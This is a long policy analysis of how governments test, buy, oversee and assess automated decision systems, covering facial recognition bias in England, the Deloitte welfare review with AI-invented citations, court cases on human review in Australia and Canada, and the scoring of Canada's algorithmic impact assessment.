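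The National Physical Laboratory (2025) published its evaluation of the Cognitec software over a year later. The journalist Quinn reports that false positive rates were 5.5 per cent for Black people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 0.04 per cent for white people. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the evaluation states that the software is more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". An official who read only that sentence would not learn that the rate for Black people was more than 100 times the rate for white people.

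The data protection regulator had not known about the bias either. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO said it was disappointed not to have been told earlier, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police. The equality duty leaves the decision-maker to weigh bias against the value of more leads, so the lower threshold was not automatically unlawful just because the police knew of the bias. But someone wrongly investigated could still bring a discrimination claim, and the police could no longer say they had not known.

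### Relying on the supplier's word

Essex Police asked its software supplier, the Israeli company Corsight, for evidence before it began using live facial recognition in August 2024. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), the force's record of how it considered the equality duty, reports that Corsight provided results from two American agencies in 2022, and that both had found its software had "one of the lowest bias differentials available of any algorithm tested".

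One of those agencies was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes its facial recognition results. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that NIST held no information supporting the accuracy figures Corsight cited or the company's claim to have essentially the least biased algorithm. Critics accused Essex Police of "parroting misleading claims". The force could have looked for the figures on NIST's website or written to the agency. Kent Police (2026) lists the same supplier-provided results as evidence in its assessment, so an unchecked claim can spread from one public body to another.

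Essex also commissioned independent tests, in which University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past police cameras in Chelmsford. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, report that the system recognised about half of those on the watchlist and was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others. It wrongly identified six people, four of whom were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample. If ethnicity made no difference, four or more of six errors would involve Black people about 4 per cent of the time.

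The National Physical Laboratory tested the same company's software and found no statistically significant differences between groups at thresholds of 55, which Essex used, and 63, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*. The two results partly agree. In the laboratory's test, too, the system matched Black men most often and white men least often, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. As with Amsterdam's pilot, the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the groups fare equally.

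Essex paused its deployments because of the possible bias, worked with the supplier, sought more academic advice and then said it was confident about resuming them. This was better than relying on the more favourable study, though it came after a year of use.

The force's operational figures could not have answered the question either. In 76 deployments, the cameras scanned about 2.6 million faces and produced 350 correct alerts and four false ones. Four false alerts are too few to compare ethnic groups. The figures also omit everyone on the watchlist who walked past unrecognised, and the Cambridge test suggests there may have been many.

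A public body can use a developer's published evaluation to choose which products to consider, but it needs evidence about its own use of the product before it makes promises to the public. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on software by Idemia, another supplier, describes a more careful purchase. The department compared bidders' algorithms in its own test environment and commissioned an independent evaluation of the winner. It planned to use the results to choose the settings, and then to monitor the system in use.

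### Secrecy and the contract

Suppliers have some good reasons for secrecy, since training data can be expensive to collect and competitors would like to know how a product works. A public body can often do without this information if it can test the product. A good test measures error rates directly, and equal numbers of male and female faces in the training data do not guarantee equal error rates. Details of the training data are still useful for explaining a difference in error rates or spotting groups that the test left out.

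If a supplier refuses both disclosure and testing, the public body can rely only on the supplier's assurances. After *Bridges*, an English authority in that position would find it hard to show that it had met the equality duty, and it may have to buy a different system.

Canada tells its federal departments to secure access in advance. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in April 2024, covers systems that make or assist administrative decisions. If a department uses proprietary software in such a system, it must ensure that:

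- it receives and safeguards every released version of the software;
- the government keeps the right to access and test the system when an audit, investigation, court case or similar proceeding requires it;
- the government can authorise outsiders to review and audit the software, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

Old versions matter because a court case may concern a decision made two years earlier with software the supplier has since replaced. The right to bring in outsiders also offers a way to avoid a dispute like the one in *Bridges*, since an independent expert could examine confidential material without publishing it.

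These clauses bind departments, and a supplier is bound only if the department writes the same terms into its contract. The right of access is limited to particular proceedings and does not clearly cover routine retesting. However, the directive does require departments to test for bias before launch and monitor results afterwards. It also requires review by at least one qualified expert for all but the lowest-impact systems, and by at least two for those with the highest impact.

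The clauses on proprietary software are better suited to a program that a department installs than to a language model that runs on the supplier's computers, since the supplier may be unwilling to hand over a copy. A department could instead ask the supplier to keep a fixed version available, give several weeks' notice before changing it, and let the department run its tests on the replacement first. The directive requires delivery of released versions but has no express clause on advance notice. Notice matters even for products that change less often. Roberts told the court in *Bridges* that NEC typically released a new version of its algorithm every year.

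Departments have the most bargaining power before they sign. A small council may have little even then, but several councils buying the same product could ask for the same terms and share the cost of testing.

### Hiring an outside reviewer

A public body can also hire an independent reviewer to examine its system. In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the welfare penalty system under which a computer had unlawfully cancelled payments. The department asked whether its policies, business rules and software applied the framework lawfully. It also asked about urgent risks, the software's performance and the quality of the department's oversight.

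Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) was more limited than its title suggests. Deloitte did not follow Australia's formal auditing and assurance standards, give legal advice, assess whether individual decisions were legally valid, or guarantee the accuracy of what the department had told it. Even if the review had found nothing wrong, a minister could not have cited it as proof that the framework was lawful.

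Deloitte's review stated that "assurance cannot be provided" about the decisions the software produced, the policies and business rules behind them, or the department's governance. It found that programmers had repeatedly bypassed the software's original design with quick fixes, which left thousands of lines of duplicated or conflicting code. The department had no record linking each rule in the software to the legal requirement it was meant to implement.

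The department had reported three "IT defects" affecting at least 1,326 people, but Deloitte concluded that two of them were design flaws from 2018, when the builders translated the policy into software incorrectly. Because the program had worked as designed, this finding made Deloitte more confident in its technical stability but less confident in the decisions. Staff introduced the other defect while repairing an earlier one. Another 45 people had their payments cancelled after the department had decided to pause cancellations of that type.

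Deloitte's report also had serious faults. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher, noticed that it credited a law professor he knew of with a book on a subject outside her field. The book did not exist. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) describes other references to non-existent research and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. A corrected version removed them and disclosed that Deloitte had used Azure OpenAI, a service for running language models. Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee, while an opposing senator called for a full refund.

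Deloitte's Australian chief executive wrote in the firm's *Apology* (2025) that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The first corrected version of the report, dated 26 September 2025, appeared on 3 October. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced that version with another on 3 February 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). Anyone citing the report therefore needs to say which version they mean.

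Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings. There is good reason to agree about the most important findings, because they are supported by evidence from outside Deloitte that does not depend on the invented book or quotation. The department supplied the figure of 1,326 and confirmed the 45 later cancellations. The Commonwealth Ombudsman independently found that the software had cancelled payments without the consideration the law required.

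Readers should treat other parts of the report with more caution. Deloitte cites academic research to argue that tailoring compliance rules to individuals improves trust and results, so readers should check that the studies exist and support this claim. Deloitte's findings about the code rest partly on interviews and internal documents that the public cannot inspect. The department can inspect the documents, and should have checked a sample of the report's claims against them before publishing it.

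### The file behind a supplier's claim

Before repeating a supplier's claim, for example that its facial recognition software is free of bias, an official should have at least these records.

| Record | What it needs to contain |
|---|---|
| The original test report | The full results, obtained from or confirmed by whoever ran the test |
| A comparison with the body's own use | The version, settings, task and kinds of people tested, set beside those in the planned use |
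| A local or independent test | Error rates for each relevant group, with the number of people or cases behind each rate |
| Unfavourable evidence | Other tests, complaints and known faults, with the body's reasons for giving them more or less weight |
| A legal comparison | Each requirement of the governing law, matched to the step in the software or the official's work that meets it |
| The contract | Rights to test and audit, access to old versions, and notice of changes |
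| A named official and a review date | Who has read the records, and which changes would require a new test |

Each entry could be a few lines for a simple tool with little influence on decisions, but a system that recommends detention or the loss of a benefit needs much more detail.

The records may also show that the supplier's wording is too broad. A police force using Corsight's software could not defend the claim that "independent tests found no bias". It could say that the National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant differences between demographic groups at the threshold the force uses, but that a smaller street test found the system more likely to recognise Black people.

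Without such a file, an official might write "the supplier has assured us that the software is unbiased". That could be true, but readers would reasonably assume that the public body had checked. In England, it would also show that the body had relied on its supplier, which the Court of Appeal found insufficient in *Bridges*.

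## Does review by an official make up for an unreliable system?

Public bodies' most common assurance about AI is that a human makes the final decision. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, states that its tools do not refuse applications or recommend refusal, and that trained officers make every refusal. In law, such a statement may show that someone with the authority to decide did so. But that official can still overlook the system's mistakes, even though most people will take the statement to mean that somebody will catch them.

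### Why it matters who decides

Legislatures usually give a power to a particular office-holder. In England, under *Carltona* (1943), civil servants can generally use a minister's powers in the minister's name, but the minister must use some powers personally. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quashed the Irish politician Gerry Adams's 1975 convictions for trying to escape from detention. The law required the Secretary of State to consider his detention order personally, but a junior minister had done so instead, even though the detention itself might have been justified. *Carltona* concerned civil servants, for whom ministers answer to Parliament, and it does not obviously extend to software.

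An official who has the legal power to decide can also act unlawfully by letting someone else make the decision. In *Lavender* (1970), an English housing minister refused a company permission to dig gravel on good farmland because his policy was to refuse such applications unless the agriculture minister dropped his objection. The High Court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let his colleague decide. A department that told officers to refuse every applicant with a high risk score, unless its data team objected, would be open to the same criticism.

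In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered whether an official can make a decision without thinking about the matter. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest, and had asked it to cancel the interest. The officer handling the request typed some information into a template for bulk letters and sent the resulting letter without reading it. The letter said the tax office would accept A$839,115.43, including interest, if Pintarich paid by 30 January 2015. This was about A$318,000 less than he owed. He showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time.

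The tax office later said it had sent the letter in error and cancelled only a very small part of the interest. Two of the three judges accepted Pintarich's reading of the letter but ruled against him. They held that a decision to cancel interest required an official to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it, and this officer had never reached one. The High Court of Australia refused to hear a further appeal, as Campbell (2018) reports in *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*.

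Justice Kerr dissented. He thought an agency should not be able to disown what looked like a decision by pointing to its officer's private thoughts. He also noted that Australian departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static". The majority expected such situations to be rare. Kerr doubted this, and his doubt is more persuasive now that language models can draft whole letters.

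The majority's reasoning meant that Pintarich could not rely on a favourable letter, but it could also harm an agency. If software produces a refusal and no authorised officer considers the case, the agency may have made no decision that it can rely on. Legislation can prevent this by treating a computer program's decisions as the agency's own, as Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011 does. Without such a provision, an agency that says an official made the decision is partly making a claim about what the official thought.

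### Rules that depend on human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU treated this as a general prohibition, which applies even if nobody complains. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A benefits agency will usually need the last exception. The safeguards must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their view and challenge the decision.

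The case is usually called SCHUFA, after a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. The CJEU held that producing the score was itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender relied heavily on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

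Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result in the SCHUFA case depended on a factual finding about what banks did. The same reasoning would make it risky for a public body to rely on the presence of an official who almost always follows a score. However, the court was partly concerned that the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, while SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it. That problem is smaller if one agency both calculates the score and makes the decision. The Dutch data protection regulator concluded in 2020, before this judgment, that Article 22 did not cover the childcare benefit model.

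Article 22 may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it as part of the Digital Omnibus package. Negotiators provisionally agreed on the package's AI provisions in May 2026, but by June its two main parts had "diverged sharply", according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

The United Kingdom has narrowed its general prohibition on significant decisions based solely on automated processing, which now applies mainly to decisions using sensitive data such as health records. Other such decisions are lawful if the public body provides the safeguards in Article 22C of the UK GDPR. Huq notes that these safeguards do not apply where human involvement is meaningful. The legislation requires anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful to consider how far profiling, the automated evaluation of a person, produced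 the decision. It sets no minimum time for an official's review and no minimum rate at which officials must disagree with the system.

A British public body has a reason to describe its officials' involvement as meaningful, because it then avoids the duties in Article 22C. If a claimant shows that officials merely approve whatever the system recommends, the body may have breached those duties in every case it handled that way.

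German and Finnish law focus more on the kind of question being decided by computer. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows full automation only where another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. Separate provisions for tax and social security allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case.

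Under Finland's Administrative Procedure Act, as amended in 2023, an authority may automate a decision if nothing in the case needs individual consideration, or if an official has already considered everything that does. The program must follow rules that people wrote in advance, which excludes a model that learns its rules from past cases.

| Law | What it covers | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 GDPR | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Prohibited unless an exception applies |
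| UK, Article 22C | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Requires safeguards |
| Germany, section 35a | Fully automated administrative decisions | Requires a legal basis and no discretion or margin of judgement |
| Finland, Administrative Procedure Act | Automated administrative decisions | Requires human-written rules and leaves individual questions to officials |

Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, two questions needed individual consideration, but an official considered only one of them. The Finnish rule would have exposed this fault.

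### The Chinook cases

Canadian federal rules require a human to make the final decision when a system's potential impact is high. Canada's Federal Court has heard several challenges to refusals that officers made with Chinook, the immigration department's Excel-based tool. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes one part of the tool that displays information from the application, such as age and marital status, in columns, and another that provides ready-made reasons for refusal, which the officer can adapt to the applicant.

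In *Haghshenas* (2023), an applicant argued that the department had used AI to refuse him a work permit. Justice Brown found on the evidence that an officer had made the decision, and held that the use of AI does not determine whether a decision is reasonable. In *Raja* (2023), the applicant argued that Chinook made an officer's assessment unfair by extracting information and generating notes so quickly. He lost because he had no evidence that the tool had caused the officer to overlook anything important.

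Applicants have done better when they challenged the officer's reasons. The International Bar Association describes two other 2023 cases, both decided by Justice Grammond. In *Safarian*, most of the officer's notes were standard phrases that Chinook appeared to have generated. Grammond accepted that officers may use standard phrases, but set aside the study permit refusal because the reasons were illogical. In *Khosravi*, the officer had not properly considered a detailed study plan. Grammond did not find that Chinook had caused this, but warned that a decision may be unreasonable if the tool shows the officer only part of the application.

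In *Mehrara* (2024), the officer doubted that a self-employed workshop manager from Iran had good reason to study in Canada. The applicants tried to find out more about how she had used Chinook. Justice Battista set aside the refusal because it did not address the applicants' detailed evidence about their plans. He rejected the argument that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion, finding it speculative, and did not require the department to produce her working notes or the underlying spreadsheet. In his view, an officer's thoughts have little relevance to whether the written reasons are adequate.

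Battista took the applicants' concern about "risk indicators" more seriously, since the department uses a separate AI tool to look for patterns of risk. But the officer testified that she did not know what the indicators in Chinook were, and the notes on this file showed none. Battista also warned the department that systematically deleting material generated by Chinook may not be best practice.

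*Pintarich* and *Mehrara* treat an official's thinking differently. In Australia, the tax office won by proving that its officer had not done the thinking a decision requires. In Canada, judges presume that the officer considered the evidence unless the reasons suggest otherwise. That presumption spares officers from justifying their working methods in every case, but it also means the department seldom has to prove that its officers check applications. Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, adds that applicants must show how the technology affected their case, often without access to the information they need.

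Applicants can still win without that information if the reasons are bad, but they have much less chance if software produces plausible reasons and an officer approves them without reading them.

### The officer who verified everything

Canada refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, in a letter that contained invented job duties. She was a postdoctoral fellow and guest teacher at McMaster University in Ontario. The Toronto Star broke the story in March 2026. According to Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian’s permanent residence application* (2026), which relays the Star's account but gets her nationality wrong in the headline, the letter listed duties such as "wiring and assembling control circuits" and building robot panels. Adé had not claimed any of these in her application.

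The letter said that an officer had verified all generated content and that generative AI had not made or recommended the decision, according to the Toronto Star passages in haroldbasset's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, a Slashdot post. Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, said he could not understand how any human being could have made the decision.

The department replied that a human officer had made the decision and that generative AI had played no role in it. It later told New Canadian Media that officers are not allowed to use generative AI tools when deciding an application. Powell reports that the department reopened the file after Vukelic asked for reconsideration. Accounts from March and April do not give a final result.

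The department has not explained publicly where the false duties came from. If software invented them and the officer relied on them, generative AI influenced the decision, whatever role the department intended for it. If the officer refused for some other reason and the software then wrote the false duties into the letter, the letter did not give Adé the real reasons. Material from another applicant's file could also have ended up in hers. The assurance about verification could be true only if the false duties were not generated content, for instance if an officer typed them. Even then, whoever approved the letter failed to compare it with the application.

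The mistake was unusually easy to see because building robot panels is unusual work for an immunologist. A summary that changed the dates of Adé's employment by six months could have done as much damage, and an officer would have been less likely to notice it. The applicant and her lawyer found the error after the refusal. Similarly, the acting chairman of the National Endowment for the Humanities, whose typed signature appeared on letters that others had drafted, learned what was wrong with ChatGPT's rationales only during a lawsuit.

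### What studies of human oversight have found

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether a judge saw an algorithm's risk assessment before deciding whether to require cash bail. The trial covered about 1,900 criminal cases. Seeing the assessment did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. The algorithm alone would generally have done worse than the judge, and would have required unnecessary bail more often for non-white people than for white people. In this trial, the judge made up for a weaker system, but the court would have done about as well without the system.

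In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for automation bias in three Dutch experiments. They gave participants the same advice but said it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. This was also true of the 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment.

In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern, but they may have been unusually careful because they took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. The experiments are good evidence against the idea that officials automatically trust computers more than people. They do not show that officials notice bad advice, since officials could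 trust algorithms and experts equally but still trust both too much.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) compares 41 such policies with research on how people use algorithms. It concludes that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it can make a flawed system seem acceptable.

The best evidence that review can work comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who answer calls about possible child abuse use a risk score to help decide which ones to investigate. For a time, the system displayed some miscalculated scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff did. It found that staff were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the displayed score was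 wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to reject it.

These workers had spoken to the caller or read the details of the report, and could look up the family's history, so they could form a view independent of the score. An officer who sees only a machine-written summary of a file lacks this advantage, because the summary may repeat the error the officer is supposed to find.

Rare errors are also harder to catch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in images resembling airport luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Reading a visa application is a different task, and the volunteers were not trained screeners, but the result gives reason to expect that officers will become less vigilant as a model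 improves. A department that measured how well its officers caught a poor model's errors should measure this again after an upgrade.

### Measuring the review

A department can start by recording how long officers spend on each file. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that internal figures suggest Canadian officers spend less than two minutes reviewing each application for temporary residence. At 250 words a minute, an officer could read about 500 words in that time, fewer than many study plans contain. Another immigration lawyer, Mario Bellissimo, told Daily Hive about a case in which the refusal reasons had the same timestamp as the processing of the application. This could mean that nobody reviewed the file, or that the officer read it first and saved everything at once.

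Short review times can disprove a claim that officers read everything, but long times don't prove it, because an officer may leave a file open during lunch. Averages can also mislead. If 90 files take one minute each and 10 take half an hour each, the average is almost four minutes.

The override rate is the share of cases in which officials depart from the system's recommendation. If a system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and officials override it in 1 per cent, they correct at most a fifth of its errors. A higher rate is not necessarily better, as a comparison of two hypothetical offices shows. Each receives 10,000 recommendations, of which 500 are wrong.

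| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overridden | 300 | 300 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 270 | 100 |
| Right recommendations reversed | 30 | 200 |
| Errors left after review | 260 | 600 |

Officials in both offices override 3 per cent of recommendations. Those in Office A remove almost half the errors, while those in Office B add more errors than they remove. To find out which office it resembles, a department needs experienced officers to decide a random sample of its files again without seeing the recommendation or the original outcome.

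The most direct way to test how well officers catch errors is to put cases with known errors into their ordinary work, much as airport security agencies project images of fake weapons onto scans of real luggage. If a department plants 200 errors and its officers find 150, their estimated detection rate is 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 69 to 81 per cent. If the model makes a serious error in 4 per cent of 50,000 files, officers with that detection rate would miss about 500 of the 2,000 errors.

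A second officer checking each file would reduce the misses to about 125 if the two officers' mistakes were unrelated. Their mistakes would probably be related, because both officers would be reading the same plausible text. The department should therefore test pairs of officers before claiming this benefit.

The planted errors must also resemble the model's real errors. Officers who spot robot panels in an immunologist's file may still miss a wrong date or an omitted bank statement. The department should include some correct recommendations that look suspicious, so that officers cannot score well by rejecting everything. It should also report the results separately for each kind of error.

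A department also needs to examine what happens when an officer disagrees with the system. If accepting a recommendation takes one click but rejecting it requires a written explanation and a supervisor's approval, a low override rate may reflect the extra work more than the system's accuracy. Daily file targets can also discourage overrides. The department could reduce both problems by requiring equally detailed notes for either choice and counting the time spent on checks towards officers' targets.

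## What do algorithmic impact assessments prove?

An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured review of an automated system's risks and safeguards, often a questionnaire that the agency fills in itself. Several governments require agencies to complete one before using a system, and Canada's federal government has done so since 2020. A Canadian federal official can truthfully tell a court or Parliament that the department completed the assessment and that the system received a "moderate impact" rating. That rating depends on the department's answers about the system, and nobody has to run the model to produce it.

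### Which systems Canada covers

The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees the federal administration, imposes this duty in its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* estimates that the directive covers about 97 institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt. National security systems are also exempt, though the government encourages departments to follow as much of the directive as they can.

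The directive applies to a system that contributes to an administrative decision at any stage, even if an officer makes the final decision. It covers tools that score applicants or recommend an outcome, and summaries of a client's information that officers use to determine eligibility. The immigration department, IRCC, therefore needs an assessment for its AI-generated summaries if officers see them while deciding applications, whether or not the department counts them as support for decisions.

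Canada's directive excludes systems that only automate calculations or apply clear legal criteria, such as a minimum age of 18. The exclusion is sensible for an age check, but officials can misjudge what counts as a mere calculation. Robodebt's averaging was simple arithmetic, so Canadian officials might conclude that a similar scheme needed no assessment.

### How the score works

In the questionnaire, called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), risk questions add points for features that make a system more dangerous, and mitigation questions add points to a separate score for safeguards. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, as updated in May 2026, gives these totals.

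| Part of the form | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Risk total** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultation | 4 | 10 |
| Other safeguards | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation total** | **41** | **77** |

The department divides its risk points by 169 to get a percentage. If it has at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, it first deducts 15 per cent from its risk points. Since 80 per cent of 77 is 61.6, it needs 62 points if each answer earns a whole number:

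- with 61 mitigation points or fewer, score = risk points / 169
- with 62 or more, score = 0.85 × risk points / 169

A score of up to 25 per cent is Level I (little to no impact), 26 to 50 per cent is Level II (moderate), 51 to 75 per cent is Level III (high), and 76 to 100 per cent is Level IV (very high).

The questions about the algorithm, including whether its outputs can be explained and whether it keeps learning in use, are worth at most 15 points, or 9 per cent of the risk total. If a department replaced a simple scorecard with a model that nobody can interpret, its answers to these questions could raise the score by at most 9 percentage points.

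The level determines many of the department's duties. According to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risks in Canada, the Treasury Board amended the directive in June 2025, and existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply. The table shows the main duties in the draft amendments, from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

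| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell clients that the system is used | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explain the system | In general, to the public | Also to each client refused a benefit or service | As Level II | As Level II |
| Analyse effects on different groups | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consult outside experts | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
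| Who makes the final decision | The system may | The system may | A human | A human |
| Who approves the system | Senior official in charge of the programme | Same | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

At every level, departments must consult their lawyers, test the system before launch, monitor its results and tell people how to challenge a decision.

### How safeguards can remove the human decision

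Suppose a department plans to use a model to assess claims for a disability benefit. The department's answers score 98 out of 169 risk points, or 58 per cent, so the system is Level III and a human must make every final decision. The department has 61 mitigation points.

The department then consults one more group and earns another point. With 62 mitigation points, it can deduct 15 per cent from the 98 risk points, leaving 83.3. This is 49 per cent of 169, so the system is now Level II. The model is the same and makes the same mistakes, but the directive no longer requires a human to make the final decision or the head of the department to approve the system. The department still has to consult an outside expert and give each refused claimant an explanation.

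The 2023 version of the directive required a human to make the decision at Levels III and IV, and the draft amendments kept that rule. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) still described the rule this way in November 2026, although it cited the 2023 version. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also says on its current AIA page that the extent of human involvement depends on the level. The example therefore appears to hold under the amended directive.

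There is a reasonable case for the deduction, since safeguards can make a system less dangerous and departments have more reason to adopt them if doing so lowers their score. The deduction is also limited, because it moves a system from Level III to Level II only if the risk score is between about 86 and 99 points. A system at 110 points stays at Level III however many safeguards the department has.

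But the safeguards that earn the deduction may not address the risk that a human decision-maker would. The form gives points for consultation, privacy measures and audit trails as well as for data quality. A department could score highly on privacy and still have a model that overlooks medical evidence. It would be safer to let the deduction affect lesser duties, such as training, and to decide separately whether decisions can be made without a human.

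Moving to Level II also does not give the department legal authority to automate the decision. If the statute requires an officer to decide whether somebody is disabled, an officer must do so whatever the impact level.

### When the answer is unknown

The Treasury Board tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they do not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department that does not know whether it has a safeguard gets no credit for it. But the lowest score on a risk question means the lowest risk, so a department that does not know the answer may understate its risk.

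Suppose the same disability benefit model gets no deduction for safeguards, and 14 of its 98 risk points come from questions about data that its supplier will not answer. If the department chooses the lowest option for each of these questions, the score falls to 84 points, or just under 50 per cent. The system drops to Level II because the department knows less about it, so a department that persuaded its supplier to answer would face stricter duties.

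This is hard to reconcile with the duties of inquiry described earlier. After *Bridges*, an English authority that recorded "unknown" as low risk would be documenting its failure to inquire.

The instruction is easier to defend early in a project. Departments complete the AIA at the start of the design phase, when they may not have chosen a model, and again before launch to check that their answers match what they built. If they had to assume the worst about every open question, almost any early project might look dangerous. But the Treasury Board does not limit the instruction to the first round. It could ask departments to choose the highest-risk option for any answer still unknown at launch, or at least to publish the number of unknown answers next to the score.

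Readers of a published AIA should therefore look at the answers as well as the level. A low-risk answer could mean that the department investigated and found little risk, or that it never found out how much risk there was.

### Who checks the answers

The AIA records a department's answers to questions, including how the system performs for different groups of clients and what measures are meant to reduce bias and ensure accuracy. It does not measure how a model behaves. A department can base its answers on a behavioural evaluation, but completing the form does not involve carrying one out.

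Testing is a separate duty, which the draft amendments extended beyond bias to accuracy and possible infringements of human rights. Neither the amendments nor the 2023 directive specified how many cases to test or what error rate would be too high, so a department could say it had tested for accuracy whether it ran 50 tests or 50,000.

Peer review is also separate, and it begins at Level II. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* suggests allowing one to three months for it. Reviewers first check the answers in the AIA against the available evidence to confirm the impact level, and should not continue until the department has dealt with any discrepancies. They then examine matters such as data quality, fairness, privacy and the choice of model. They should have access to the model "where possible", but do not have to reproduce its outputs. Their report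 must give the date and the version of the model, and the department must publish the report or a plain-language summary before launch.

A good reviewer could catch many of the problems in a form. If a department claimed to have tested for bias, the reviewer could ask for the results and see that the test included only 12 disabled applicants. But the department chooses the reviewer and may pay them. The guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest, which the department itself must assess and manage. At Level IV, at least two experts must write independent reports, so a department would find it harder to rely on one sympathetic reviewer.

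The assessment is weakest at the boundary between Levels I and II, because the department's own score determines whether anyone outside the department reviews the system. A system with 49 risk points, or 29 per cent, would be at Level II. If the department claims 62 mitigation points, the score falls below 25 per cent and the system becomes Level I, so no peer reviewer has to check whether the safeguards behind those points exist.

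The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives a machine-learning tool used in the country's Employment Insurance programme 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points under an earlier version of the questionnaire, which put it at Level I. Because of this low score, the department needed no peer review, no analysis of effects on different groups and no notice to claimants. The answers may all be correct, since officers still handle claimants' inquiries about their files and the tool may carry little risk. But the score cannot prove this, and the directive did not require an outside expert to check the answers.

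### Keeping the form up to date

Departments must review their AIA on a schedule and whenever a system's functionality or scope changes. The Treasury Board suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people or are at Level III or IV, but lets departments choose the interval.

This Canadian rule could miss the kind of fault that made cancellations under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework unlawful, where the Act changed but the software did not. Only a scheduled review would have guaranteed that someone looked at the form again. The directive's separate duty to monitor compliance with legislation is more useful here, as long as the people monitoring read the amended Act.

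*How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) describes how the Canadian government has repeatedly re-evaluated the AIA questionnaire and updated its criteria. A score of 30 from an old version may not mean the same as a score of 30 today, so an official who quotes a score should give the versions of both the questionnaire and the model.

### What other governments ask for

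Other regimes ask agencies for different kinds of information, and few of them add up points.

| Regime | Legal force | What the agency must show |
|---|---|---|
| Canada: AIA | Internal government directive | Scored answers about risks and safeguards, published before launch |
| Netherlands: human rights assessment | Guidance, without a general statutory duty | Reasons for using the algorithm, and whether any interference with fundamental rights is justified |
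| Netherlands: Algorithm Register | Government policy | A public description of the algorithm, its purpose and its safeguards |
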